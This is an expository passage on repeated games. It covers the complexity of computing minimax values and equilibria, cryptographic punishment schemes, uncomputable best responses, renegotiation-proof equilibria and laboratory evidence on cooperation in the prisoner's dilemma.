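A threat to hold someone to their minimax value is useful only if the players can work out how to carry it out. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which here is the table of payoffs. Efficient methods exist for finding both minimax values and an equilibrium of the repeated game when there are two players. With three players, both problems are probably intractable unless the players can use cryptography.

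### A linear program for two players

A linear program minimizes or maximizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and polynomial-time algorithms can solve it. To find the harshest punishment for the row player, the column player chooses probabilities y₁, …, yₙ and a number v so as to

minimize v

subject to Σⱼ a(i, j) yⱼ ≤ v for every row i,

Σⱼ yⱼ = 1 and yⱼ ≥ 0 for every column j.

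Each inequality in the second line keeps one of the row player's actions from earning more than v, so the smallest possible v is the minimax value.

Suppose a thief picks one of three houses, which contain loot worth 1, 2 and 3, and a guard watches one of them. The thief gets nothing at the watched house. The inequalities for the thief's three actions are

1 − y₁ ≤ v, 2(1 − y₂) ≤ v and 3(1 − y₃) ≤ v.

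If the guard tried to make all three houses equally attractive, the probabilities of not watching them would be v, v/2 and v/3. These must add up to 2, so v would be 12/11 and y₁ would be −1/11, which is impossible. The guard should therefore never watch the cheapest house. Making the other two equally attractive requires v/2 + v/3 = 1, so v = 6/5, y₂ = 2/5 and y₃ = 3/5. The cheapest house then yields 1, less than 6/5, so the thief has no reason to go there.

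We can check the answer by solving the thief's problem, which is the dual linear program. A thief who picks the second house with probability 3/5 and the third with probability 2/5 expects at least 6/5 wherever the guard stands, so no punishment can push v below 6/5.

The same program works for any number of punishers who share a hidden signal, with one column for each combination of their actions. Since the correlated minimax value equals the maximin value, this gives both. If two punishers mix independently, however, the constraints become

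Σⱼ Σₖ a(i, j, k) yⱼ zₖ ≤ v,

which contain products of unknowns. With z fixed, this is a linear program in y, but the two punishers have to find y and z together.

### From minimax values to an equilibrium

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is harder than finding a minimax value, even with two players. The problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in that class, including discrete versions of finding a fixed point. Computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

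Equilibria are easier to compute when a game is repeated. Littman and Stone's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (2005) turns the folk theorem into an efficient algorithm for two players who care about their long-run average payoffs. Two linear programs give the minimax values and the mixed strategies that enforce them. The players then need a feasible pair of payoffs that gives each at least their minimax value. Munoz de Cote and Littman's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* aims for the *egalitarian point*, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their minimax values.

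In Harsanyi's game, for example, the minimax values are 3/2 and 8/5, and the best outcomes to combine are (3, 1) and (1, 4). If the players use (3, 1) in a fraction 1 − t of the rounds and (1, 4) in the rest, they gain 3/2 − 2t and 3t − 3/5 over their minimax values. These gains are equal at t = 0.42, where the players average 2.16 and 2.26. To get these averages, the column player always chooses x, while the row player repeats a cycle of 29 rounds of x and 21 of y. If either player deviates, the other permanently switches to the mixture that holds the deviator to 3/2 or 8/5. Both players do better than in the one-shot equilibrium, which gives them their minimax values.

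If no outcome gives both players more than their minimax values, Munoz de Cote and Littman have them play their maximin strategies. These form an equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but not always in other games. Suppose player 1 has the payoffs of matching pennies and player 2 always gets 0. Every strategy of player 2 is then a maximin strategy, including always showing heads, and player 1 does better against that by showing heads than by playing the maximin strategy of tossing a coin. The players can avoid this by using threats here too, because when payoffs are long-run averages, a threat deters a player even if the agreement gives that player exactly the minimax value.

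Munoz de Cote and Littman apply the method to games in which each round is itself a stochastic game, which may have too many strategies to list in a table. Their algorithm instead treats the two players as a single decision-maker who maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs, then adjusts the weights. Each adjustment at least halves the area of the triangle in which a better point could lie, so the number of adjustments grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

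Repeated games in which players discount future payoffs require other methods. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) gives an algorithm that works for any discount factor and finds approximate equilibria with credible threats.

### Punishers who have to colour a graph

A graph consists of nodes, some of which are linked. A valid three-colouring gives each node one of three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Deciding whether a graph has such a colouring is *NP-hard*, meaning that an efficient method for it could be adapted to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

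Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, turn any graph with n nodes into a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 each name a node and a colour. Player 1 picks one of these opponents and guesses which node that opponent named. Player 1 gets 1 in the following cases and 0 otherwise:

- the guess is right,
- the opponents name the same node with different colours,
- the opponents name linked nodes with the same colour.

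If a valid colouring exists, the opponents can agree on it beforehand. Each then picks a node at random and names its colour. They never contradict each other, so player 1 can win only by guessing, which succeeds with probability 1/n. The opponents cannot lower this probability, because each must name some node with probability at least 1/n. The minimax value is therefore 1/n.

If no valid colouring exists, the minimax value is at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). If an opponent names some node with at least that probability, player 1 can guarantee this value by guessing that node. Otherwise, each opponent names every node with probability at least 2/(3n), so every pair of nodes comes up with probability at least 4/(9n²). Suppose we draw a colour for every node from player 2's strategy, and another from player 3's. If the two colourings never contradicted each other, they would be identical and valid,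 which is impossible. At least one pair of nodes therefore always has contradictory colours, so player 1 catches the opponents with probability at least 4/(9n²). A random guess gives player 1 an independent 1/n chance of winning, and for n ≥ 4 the total probability is at least 1/n + 1/(3n²).

A graph of four nodes with every pair linked needs four colours, so the minimax value of its game is at least 13/48, or about 0.271. If a four-node graph has a valid three-colouring, the value is 0.25.

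The problem is hard only because the opponents share no secret. If they had a signal hidden from player 1, they could always name the same random node and the same colour, and hold player 1 to 1/n on any graph. The correlated minimax value therefore does not depend on the colouring, which is why it is easy to compute.

Each opponent has N = 3n actions, so the gap of 1/(3n²) equals 3/N². Borgs and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to approximate the minimax value within 3/N² in three-player games with N actions per player and payoffs of 0 and 1. They also prove that computing the values is NP-hard in symmetric three-player games and in congestion games with many players, where players choose routes through a network and slow each other down. The values are easier to approximate in games where each player has a small fixed number of actions and only the number of others choosing each action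 matters.

The exact value may be even harder to compute. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Hansen proved in 2019 that deciding whether a player's minimax value in a three-player game is at most 0 is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

### How accurate an efficient estimate can be

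Hansen and colleagues strengthen the hardness result by copying actions. If each player has n actions and we copy every action until each player has N = nᶜ actions, the minimax value stays the same. The error of 3/n² equals 3/N^(2/c), which is larger than 1/N^ε when c is at least 2/ε. So for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to approximate the value within 1/n^ε, which shrinks very slowly if ε is small.

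They also give an algorithm for any fixed error ε. It uses a theorem by Richard Lipton and Neal Young: in a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a player with n actions can get within ε of the value by choosing uniformly from a list of about (ln n)/(2ε²) actions, with repeats allowed. Take the best independent punishment and hold player 3's mixture fixed. Player 2 then faces a two-player game and can switch to such a list while raising player 1's payoff by at most ε. Player 3 can then do the same with player 2's list fixed, so the total increase is at most 2ε. The algorithm tries every pair of lists and keeps the best.

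Its running time is quasi-polynomial, n^(O(log n)/ε²), which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm is hardly practical, because with 100 actions and a total error of 0.1, each list has 922 entries and each punisher has more than 10¹⁰⁰ lists to try.

Lists of a fixed length c would make the algorithm polynomial, but they are too short to approximate the minimax value in every game. Suppose players 2 and 3 each have m actions, and player 1 has one action for every way of choosing c of player 2's actions and c of player 3's. Player 1 gets 1 if both opponents play chosen actions and 0 otherwise. Opponents who mix evenly over all their actions hold player 1 to an expected payoff of (c/m)², but if each uses at most c actions, player 1 can choose sets that contain them all and get 1.

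The problem is easier when player 1 has few actions. If player 1 has k actions, each punisher needs at most k actions, so one can search for the best combination in polynomial time for any fixed k.

Hansen and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve some constant error, such as 0.01. Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin (2012) show in *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant* that none can achieve an error below about 0.19 if planted cliques are hard to detect. A planted clique is a small group of nodes, all linked to each other, hidden in an otherwise random graph. In their game, player 1 has an action that gives a payoff when the two punishers pick nodes that are not linked, and others that give a payoff when a punisher concentrates on too few nodes. If the graph contains a large, densely linked group, the punishers can pick nodes from it, and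 the minimax value is close to 0. Otherwise it is close to (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. An approximation with an error below half of that would reveal whether the graph contains such a group.

Strictly speaking, the question is still open, because nobody has proved the assumption. An unconditional proof that no such algorithm exists would also prove that P and NP differ. The short lists are easy to check, so if P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find the best ones.

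### The kibitzer

Players may not need to know their minimax values to find an equilibrium of a repeated game, since they could play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round. Borgs and colleagues therefore prove a separate result about finding *any* equilibrium of a repeated game. They add a third player to a two-player game, called a kibitzer after onlookers who comment on other people's play. The kibitzer names one of the other two players and suggests a different action. If that player would have earned more by following the suggestion, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If the player would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. All other payoffs are 0.

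If both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whichever one the kibitzer names has to pay the kibitzer 2, because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3.

Payments in this new game always add up to 0. Each player can get at least 0 against any independent mixtures of the others. The original players can do this by playing a best response in the original game, and the kibitzer can do it by naming player 1 and suggesting an action drawn from player 1's own mixture. So everyone gets exactly 0 in every equilibrium of the repeated game. If the two original players did not play an equilibrium of the original game in some round, the kibitzer could get more than 0 in that round and go back to copying player 1 afterwards. The original players must therefore play such an equilibrium in every round that can occur.

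An algorithm that finds equilibria of three-player repeated games would thus also solve the PPAD-hard problem of finding equilibria of two-player one-shot games. The argument extends to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Borgs and colleagues simulate the repeated game, with a third player, the kibitzer, who always best-responds, until the other two players' mixed strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the original two-player game.

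The simulation takes more rounds when the players are more patient. Borgs and colleagues write the discount factor as 1 − δ, so patient players have δ near 0, not near 1. The simulation takes about 1/δ rounds, and their theorem requires 1/δ to be at most polynomial in the size of the game.

Nobody can get more than their minimax value in this game, so most folk theorems don't apply to it. Borgs and colleagues address this by suggesting an extra option that lets players slightly lower the others' payoffs without changing their own. The minimax values would then fall below 0, but the proof still works if the reductions are small compared with the permitted error.

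The theorem also limits what players can learn, because if an efficient learning rule were always a best response to itself, having every player use it would compute an equilibrium. Borgs and colleagues discuss the popular *no-regret* rules, which make a player do about as well on average as the best fixed action would have done against the others' actual moves. That comparison ignores how the others would have reacted to the fixed action. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a form of regret that includes these reactions. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, ordinary no-regret play leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each and have little regret in the new sense. The paper's algorithms can learn some subgame-perfect equilibria, but minimizing the new regret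 directly requires either a subroutine that solves hard optimization problems or opponents who change their strategies slowly.

### Secrets that a deviator cannot decrypt

Halpern and colleagues accept the proof of Borgs and colleagues but not their conclusion that repeated games are intractable. They argue that if we care about efficient algorithms because real players have limited computing power, we should also assume that deviators have limited computing power.

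The players repeat a fixed sequence of actions until somebody deviates. The other players then use public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. They have no separate channel, so they send messages through their moves. Each player divides their actions into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1.

1. Each punisher generates a pair of keys and spells out the public one.
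2. One punisher picks a random number, encrypts it with each of the others' public keys, and spells out the results.
3. The punishers decrypt the number and use it as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which tells them all which combination of actions to play in each later round.

The deviator sees every move but cannot recover the seed in polynomial time. The punishers can therefore follow the correlated punishment from the linear program, and the deviator expects at most negligibly more than the correlated minimax value. Exchanging the messages takes a polynomial number of rounds, which matters little if the players are patient enough.

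Secret correlation can also hurt the kibitzer, who can always get at least 0 against independent mixtures. Suppose the two original players each get 1 if they pick the same number, 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. If a secret coin tells them which number to pick, they always match. Whichever number the kibitzer suggests is wrong half the time, so the kibitzer loses 1/2 on average.

The two results rest on different assumptions:

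| | Borgs and colleagues | Halpern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Players' strategies** | Polynomial-time, using only the public history | Polynomial-time, with private memory |
| **Possible deviations** | Any strategy at all | Polynomial-time strategies |
| **Unproved assumption** | No efficient randomized algorithm solves every PPAD problem | Secure public-key encryption exists |
| **Finding an approximate equilibrium with three players** | Intractable | Possible in polynomial time if players are patient enough |

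The limit on deviations matters most, because a deviator with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, and private memory would then not help the punishers. Halpern and colleagues have the more consistent model, since it would be odd to assume that players cannot compute an equilibrium but can compute a deviation that requires breaking a code.

The result can be extended to credible threats by limiting the length of punishments. This creates a further problem, because once a public key is known, there is always some short program that happens to contain the matching private key. Using that program counts as a profitable deviation even if the deviator has no efficient way to find it. The players therefore replace their keys regularly, so that a deviator never gains much from knowing one private key.

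### Best responses that no program can compute

Even in a two-player repeated game, a player who knows the opponent's strategy may be unable to compute a best response. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) determines when this can happen if players care about their long-run average payoffs.

Player 2 sets player 1 an endless series of tests. Test t is about what program t, in a numbered list of all computer programs, does when given its own number as input. If it outputs 0, player 1 should choose action C. If it outputs anything else, player 1 should choose D. If it never stops, either action is fine. Player 2 runs the programs for longer and longer, and punishes player 1 forever after finding a wrong answer. Player 2's strategy is easy to program, and giving all the right answers is a best response to it.

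But no program can give all the right answers. If one did, we could write a second program that, for any input t, works out the first program's answer to test t, then outputs 1 if that answer is C and 0 if it is D. Let m be the second program's number. If the first program's answer to test m is C, the second program outputs 1, so the right answer was D. If the first program's answer is D, the second program outputs 0, so the right answer was C.

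Some strategies have no best response. Suppose player 2 punishes until player 1 first chooses a certain action in some round t, and from then on punishes only in every (t + 1)th round. Player 1 can always raise its long-run average by waiting one more round, but does worst by never choosing the action.

Dargaj and Simonsen prove that strategies of both kinds exist exactly when some outcome gives player 1 more than their minimax value against pure punishments. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. Vicki Knoblauch had found a strategy for it in the 1990s that has no computable best response, and Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang later found one that runs in polynomial time and against which no computable response is even approximately optimal.

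The tests can also be part of a Nash equilibrium. If they take place only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, they become too rare to affect average payoffs. Player 1's equilibrium strategy is then a best response that no computer could follow. But the players can avoid such equilibria, because computable strategies can also support every individually rational payoff combination that is an average of the outcomes with rational weights.

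## How much the folk theorem predicts

Even when players have computed every equilibrium of a repeated game, the folk theorem doesn't help them choose one. Economists have complained about this for decades. As Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) recall in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Jean Tirole called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin themselves wrote in 1993 that the theory had been "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions.

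The complaint gets stronger if we look at players' actions as well as their average payoffs. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, proves that under mild conditions any pattern of actions over any finite number of rounds can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. As Rasmusen puts it, "Nothing can be excluded". Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma player 1 cooperates for ten rounds while player 2 defects, and both cooperate from then on. If either departs from this plan, both defect for ever. Player 1 gets 0 in each of the first ten rounds, less than the minimax value of 1, but is willing to follow the plan if 3δ¹⁰ ≥ 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.90. Someone who watched only those ten rounds would not see the later cooperation that makes the plan worthwhile for player 1.

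Rasmusen answers the complaint by saying that economists should treat the theorem as a warning. The theorem identifies only which outcomes are possible, so modelling some behaviour as an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game explains very little unless the modeller also shows why the players would choose that equilibrium over all the others.

This reading seems right, but the theorem still has two implications that an experimenter can test. No equilibrium gives a player an average payoff below the minimax value. And any agreement that a player would be tempted to break requires a minimum level of patience, which the threshold formula gives for Nash equilibrium.

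The theories of selection disagree. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, list several that apply ideas from evolution. Oscar Volij (2002) found that always defecting is the only strategy that survives in the long run when simple machines play the game and occasionally change strategy at random. But Fudenberg and Maskin, among others, found conditions under which only cooperative strategies are evolutionarily stable.

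### A hundred thermostats

A deliberately absurd example from 2023 shows how little the theorem's conditions exclude. A hundred prisoners share a room, and each has a dial that can be set from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. Each prisoner's payoff in a round is the negative of the temperature, and nobody can die or leave. Turning a dial down always cools the room, so everyone chooses 30 if the game is played only once.

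Now suppose the game is repeated and everyone follows a rule that keeps all dials at 99. If anyone departs from the rule, all dials go to 100 in the next round and then back to 99. Setting a dial below 100 during a punishment round is also a departure, so it leads to another round at 100.

The worst the other 99 prisoners can do to one of them is to choose 100 each. The victim's best response is 30, which makes the temperature

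(99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3.

This is each prisoner's minimax outcome. Since a lower temperature is better, 99 is individually rational, if only just.

To see whether the rule is also subgame perfect, we need to check one deviation at a time. In a normal round, a prisoner who chooses 30 lowers the temperature from 99 to 98.31, a gain of 0.69. The next round is then at 100 instead of 99, a loss of 1. This is not worthwhile if δ ≥ 0.69. In a punishment round, choosing 30 lowers the temperature from 100 to 99.3, a gain of 0.7, and again makes the next round one degree hotter. So the rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

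δ ≥ 0.7.

For a normal temperature of T, the same calculation gives δ ≥ 0.7/(100 − T). A normal temperature of 90 therefore needs a discount factor of only 0.07, and patient prisoners can sustain any temperature from 30 to just below 99.3.

If the punishment were permanent, with every dial staying at 100 after a deviation, the rule would still be a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. Once the punishment had begun, any prisoner could choose 30 and gain 0.7 per round without making later rounds any worse.

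All hundred players have identical payoffs. In the three-player matching game, identical payoffs made it impossible to hold everyone to their minimax values with credible threats. That obstacle is absent here, because setting every dial to 100 minimaxes everyone at once.

By the calculation above, a patient prisoner loses by refusing to punish someone for cooling the room, even though most people's first reaction is that nobody would punish them.

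Other objections are more serious. One is that the arrangement might not withstand small mistakes. Suppose each dial slips to 30 by accident with probability p in every round, and nobody can tell a slip from a deliberate choice. Following the rule then prevents a punishment only if none of the other 99 dials slips, and slips also slightly reduce the difference between a normal round and a punishment round. The condition becomes

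δ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.7.

Even for the most patient prisoners, this fails once p exceeds about 0.36%, or one slip per prisoner in 280 rounds. So a norm of 99 is indeed fragile, but a norm of 98 survives slips of 1% if δ is at least 0.96, and a norm of 90 survives them if δ is at least 0.19. With a norm of 90 and slips of 1%, someone triggers a punishment in 63% of rounds, which raises the average temperature to about 95.7.

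Prisoners can also escape the 99-degree equilibrium easily if they act together. Two prisoners who both choose 30 for good bring the temperature down to 98.6, which is better than 99, even when the other 98 punish them in every round. Against a norm of 90, it would take fifteen prisoners. This is a fair criticism of the example as a prediction, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection cover only deviations by one player at a time.

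A single stubborn prisoner can lead the others to lower their dials if they learn from what they see. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* points out that if one prisoner always leaves the dial at 30, the rule calls for 100 in every round from then on. Since the punishment can't get any worse, each of the others does better by choosing 30 as well.

The same post describes a more robust version. The dials start at 99 − m, and in each later round the setting is 99 − m plus one degree for each prisoner who broke the rule in the previous round, up to a limit of 100. With m = 10, if ten prisoners refuse to cooperate, the other ninety set their dials to 99 and the room is at 92.1 degrees. If one more refuses, the temperature falls by 0.69, but in the next round ninety dials go up by one degree, which raises it by 0.9. The ninety keep cooperating if δ is at least about 0.78. This stops working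 at around m = 30, because seventy dials going up by one degree add only 0.7, barely more than the 0.69 gained by refusing.

The most damaging objection is that the theorem assumes the prisoners' expectations without explaining how they learned them. In an equilibrium, the prisoners expect everyone to return to the rule after any history, even one in which somebody has ignored it a thousand times. The theorem doesn't explain why they would go on expecting this either. A critic who says that such a rule would never arise is therefore not contradicting the theorem, which only describes what would happen if everyone already believed in the rule.

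### Agreeing to skip the punishment

Prisoners who can talk to each other can all agree to turn their dials down, which is a quicker way out than learning. But talking can also do harm, because players may agree to skip a punishment that a good outcome depends on.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) shows this with a two-round game much like the earlier one with actions C, D and E. The players can get 4 each in the first round by threatening to play the worse equilibrium in the second, which gives them 1 each instead of 3. But if someone does cheat, both players would rather ignore it and take 3 each. If they expect to do so, the threat no longer supports cooperation in the first round, and the most they can get is 3 each in each round. They end up with a total of 6 each instead of 7 because they are free to agree on the better equilibrium later.

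In longer games with a known end, renegotiation can lead to very specific predictions, some of them strange. In another of Ray's examples, a lender makes a loan in each round at a fixed interest rate and decides which of two projects the borrower may invest in. One project is better for the borrower, and the lender is indifferent between them. Suppose the interest rate is 10%, defaulting costs the borrower 11, and the borrower earns more from the better project than from the worse one, by 55% of the loan.

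In the last round a loan of 10 is safe, since repaying it costs 11. One round earlier, the lender can also threaten to impose the worse project after a default, so a loan of 15 is safe, and in the round before that, 22.5. But if the worse project can absorb only 20, imposing it in the round with a loan of 22.5 would also reduce the lender's interest. Both sides would then prefer the better project even after a default, so the threat is not credible, and the safe loan one round earlier is only 10. Over six rounds the loans are 22.5, 15, 10, 22.5, 15 and 10, so cooperation breaks down periodically although nobody has done anything wrong.

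*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) gives the standard definition of renegotiation-proofness for infinitely repeated games with two players. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray proposed the same idea independently. A continuation is the play that an equilibrium prescribes from some history onwards. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations gives both players strictly more than another. If one did, players who reached the worse continuation could agree to switch to the better one.

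In the prisoner's dilemma, this removes the most familiar threat, that both players will defect forever after a deviation. They would then get 1 each, while the original agreement gives them 3 each, so both would want to restart the agreement.

Cooperation can still be sustained with a different punishment. After player 1 defects, player 1 has to cooperate for a round while player 2 defects, and then both cooperate again. Player 2 gets 5 in the punishment round, so player 2 doesn't want to call it off. Player 1 gets 0 in that round and could get 1 by defecting, but that would restart the punishment. With this one-round punishment, cooperation is an equilibrium if δ ≥ 2/3.

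Players with a public coin can sustain cooperation with less patience. After each round of penance, they return to cooperation with probability (1 − δ)/(2δ) and otherwise repeat the penance. Player 1 then expects an average payoff of 1, the same as from permanent mutual defection, while player 2 expects more than 3. This makes cooperation possible whenever δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for Nash equilibrium.

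Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that patient players can sustain every feasible and individually rational outcome of the game with punishments that benefit the punisher. Renegotiation therefore rules out some threats in this game, but patient players can still reach all the same outcomes. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in a short reply titled *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, confirmed that requiring renegotiation-proofness doesn't raise the discount factor needed for mutual cooperation, contrary to a claim in their own early notes.

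Other games are less fortunate. According to Farrell and Maskin, patient players can sustain payoffs v₁ and v₂ if, for each player, there is a pair of actions to use as a punishment such that

- the punished player, even when best-responding, gets less than their agreed payoff,
- the other player gets at least their own agreed payoff.

These conditions are also nearly necessary. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found a mistake in one step of the proof and corrected it under slightly stronger requirements.

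The two firms from the earlier sections show what the conditions exclude. The monopoly profit is 36, and a sufficiently patient pair could split it 35 to 1 if each threatened to flood the market. To hold the second firm below 1, the first would have to produce more than 10 units, and even with its rival shut down it would then earn less than 20. A firm that gets 35 under the agreement would never insist on that. In general, if the smaller share is v, the larger firm can punish without loss only if

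24√v − 4v ≥ 36 − v,

which requires v to be at least 4. Each firm must therefore get more than a ninth of the monopoly profit. The leader-and-follower agreement, with profits of 18 and 9, is still possible, though not with the earlier punishment, which hurt both firms. Instead, a follower who cheats has to shut down for a while as the leader produces 7 units and earns 35. If the leader cheats, it shuts down and the follower produces 6.

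In some games only the one-shot equilibrium is left. Farrell and Maskin discuss a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. The equilibrium gives each player 1/3, but two patient players who took turns winning could get 1/2 each. By playing the action that beats the opponent's most likely action, a player can win with the probability of that action. The opponent can't win more often than that, because only one of the three actions beats any given action. So whoever carries out a punishment gets no more from it than the punished player could get. Combined with the two conditions, this forces the players' payoffs to be equal after every history. If one history led to higher payoffs than another, both players would want to switch to it, so all histories must lead to the same payoffs. Then nobody can be rewarded or punished. But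 almost all games have an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players are patient.

The same reasoning rules out the hot room. The prisoners have identical payoffs, so whenever two continuations differ in payoff, everyone prefers the same one. A renegotiation-proof rule must therefore give the same payoffs after every history. With no threat of punishment, everyone chooses 30. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definition suits games with more than two players, because smaller groups might make their own agreements, but here every group would want the same thing.

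Weak renegotiation-proofness does little to narrow the set of equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma. Even permanent mutual defection passes, because it has only one continuation and so the players have no other to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a *strongly renegotiation-proof* equilibrium, which is weakly renegotiation-proof and has no continuation that another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium improves on for both players. For patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves exactly the efficient payoffs, those where neither player can gain without the other losing. For the two firms, it leaves only divisions of the full monopoly profit in which each gets more than a quarter, which rules out the leader-and-follower agreement as well. But some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. For example, none exists when sufficiently patient firms compete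 by setting prices instead of quantities.

The payoffs that players can sustain also depend heavily on what happens to the original agreement once they start to renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin report a model by Peter DeMarzo in which any player can at any time insist on returning to the original agreement. In a class of two-player games, this again lets patient players sustain all strictly individually rational payoffs.

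### What people do in the laboratory

For patient players in a prisoner's dilemma, the folk theorem alone allows anything from permanent defection to efficient cooperation, while strong renegotiation-proofness predicts efficient cooperation. Experimenters can't make people play forever, so since the 1970s they have used a random draw after each round to determine whether the game continues. The probability of another round serves as the discount factor.

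In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students at New York University play by computer with anonymous partners. Mutual defection paid each player 25 points, while a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48 points, and the continuation probability was 1/2 or 3/4, making six versions. The students got new partners at random after each repeated game, and each played between 23 and 77 games of the same version, which gave them more chance to learn than people had in earlier studies.

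By the threshold formula, cooperation requires a continuation probability of 0.72, 0.4 or 0.08, depending on the reward. It is therefore an equilibrium in every version except the one with a reward of 32 and a continuation probability of 1/2. The last column gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games:

| Continuation probability | Reward for cooperation | Equilibrium? | Trust needed | Cooperation |
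|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 32 | no | – | 10% |
| **1/2** | 40 | yes | 72% | 19% |
| **1/2** | 48 | yes | 38% | 39% |
| **3/4** | 32 | yes | 81% | 26% |
| **3/4** | 40 | yes | 27% | 61% |
| **3/4** | 48 | yes | 16% | 85% |

As the theory predicts, students learned to stop cooperating where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Cooperation in the first round of a game fell from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to under 6% in games that began after about 110 rounds. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, it rose only from 39% to 50% on average and varied widely between versions. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that being an equilibrium action may be necessary for cooperation to take hold among experienced players, but isn't sufficient. Renegotiation doesn't explain the differences, since mutual cooperation is renegotiation-proof under most definitions in all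 five versions where it is an equilibrium.

The column headed "Trust needed" offers a better explanation. Suppose a student expects the other player to use one of two strategies, either always defecting or cooperating until someone defects and defecting from then on. With a reward of 40 and a continuation probability of 1/2, the cooperative strategy averages 40 points against itself and 18.5 against a defector. Always defecting averages 37.5 and 25. If the other player is cooperative with probability p, cooperating is better only if

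40p + 18.5(1 − p) > 37.5p + 25(1 − p),

so p must be above 72%. With a continuation probability of 3/4, it need only be above 27%. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases, because an equilibrium takes the other player's strategy as known. Real students don't know it, and in the first case they need to be very confident. The order isn't perfect, as the version that requires 81% trust produced a little more cooperation than the one that requires 72%.

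Cooperation is *risk-dominant* if it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to be of either kind, which means the trust needed is below 50%. With the payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1 used elsewhere for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 but risk-dominant only from δ = 0.6. In the experiment, cooperation rose with experience from 47% to 71% where it was risk-dominant, and fell from 31% to 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. However, in three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, it was lower in the last game than in the first.

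Students also learned from their partners. In the version with a reward of 40 and a continuation probability of 3/4, those whose last partner had begun by cooperating were 34 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating. Groups playing the same game could therefore drift towards different outcomes, as one would expect when a game has several equilibria and past play determines which one is reached.

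The students' punishments were milder than those in most proofs of the folk theorem. Once the students had experience, always defecting and tit for tat together accounted for about 80% of the data. Permanent punishment explained some of the rest, but its estimated share was not statistically significant.

For their later survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. In the first round of the seventh game, 14% cooperated where cooperation was not an equilibrium and 49% where it was. The corresponding figures for risk dominance are 16% and 56%. Cooperation became common only where it was worthwhile even for players with little trust in the other side. (Almost three quarters of the subjects come from papers that one or both of them had written, but the main results also hold in the other researchers'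 data.)

The pooled data help explain why early experiments were discouraging. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play a single repeated game under each set of conditions, and first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% when the continuation probability went up from about 0.1 to 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the newer data that, with the same payoffs, the same increase would have raised cooperation from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth game.

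In the pooled data, people also cooperate less when the loss from cooperating with a defector is larger. The threshold formula leaves out this loss because in equilibrium nobody who cooperates expects to suffer it. The effect makes sense if people are unsure what the other player will do.

Whether a game has a known end also affects cooperation. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found more cooperation in games that ended randomly than in fixed-length games that lasted equally long on average. But the discount factor doesn't capture everything about the future. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) created the same discount rate in several ways in the laboratory and found that people defected more when they expected the interaction to last longer.

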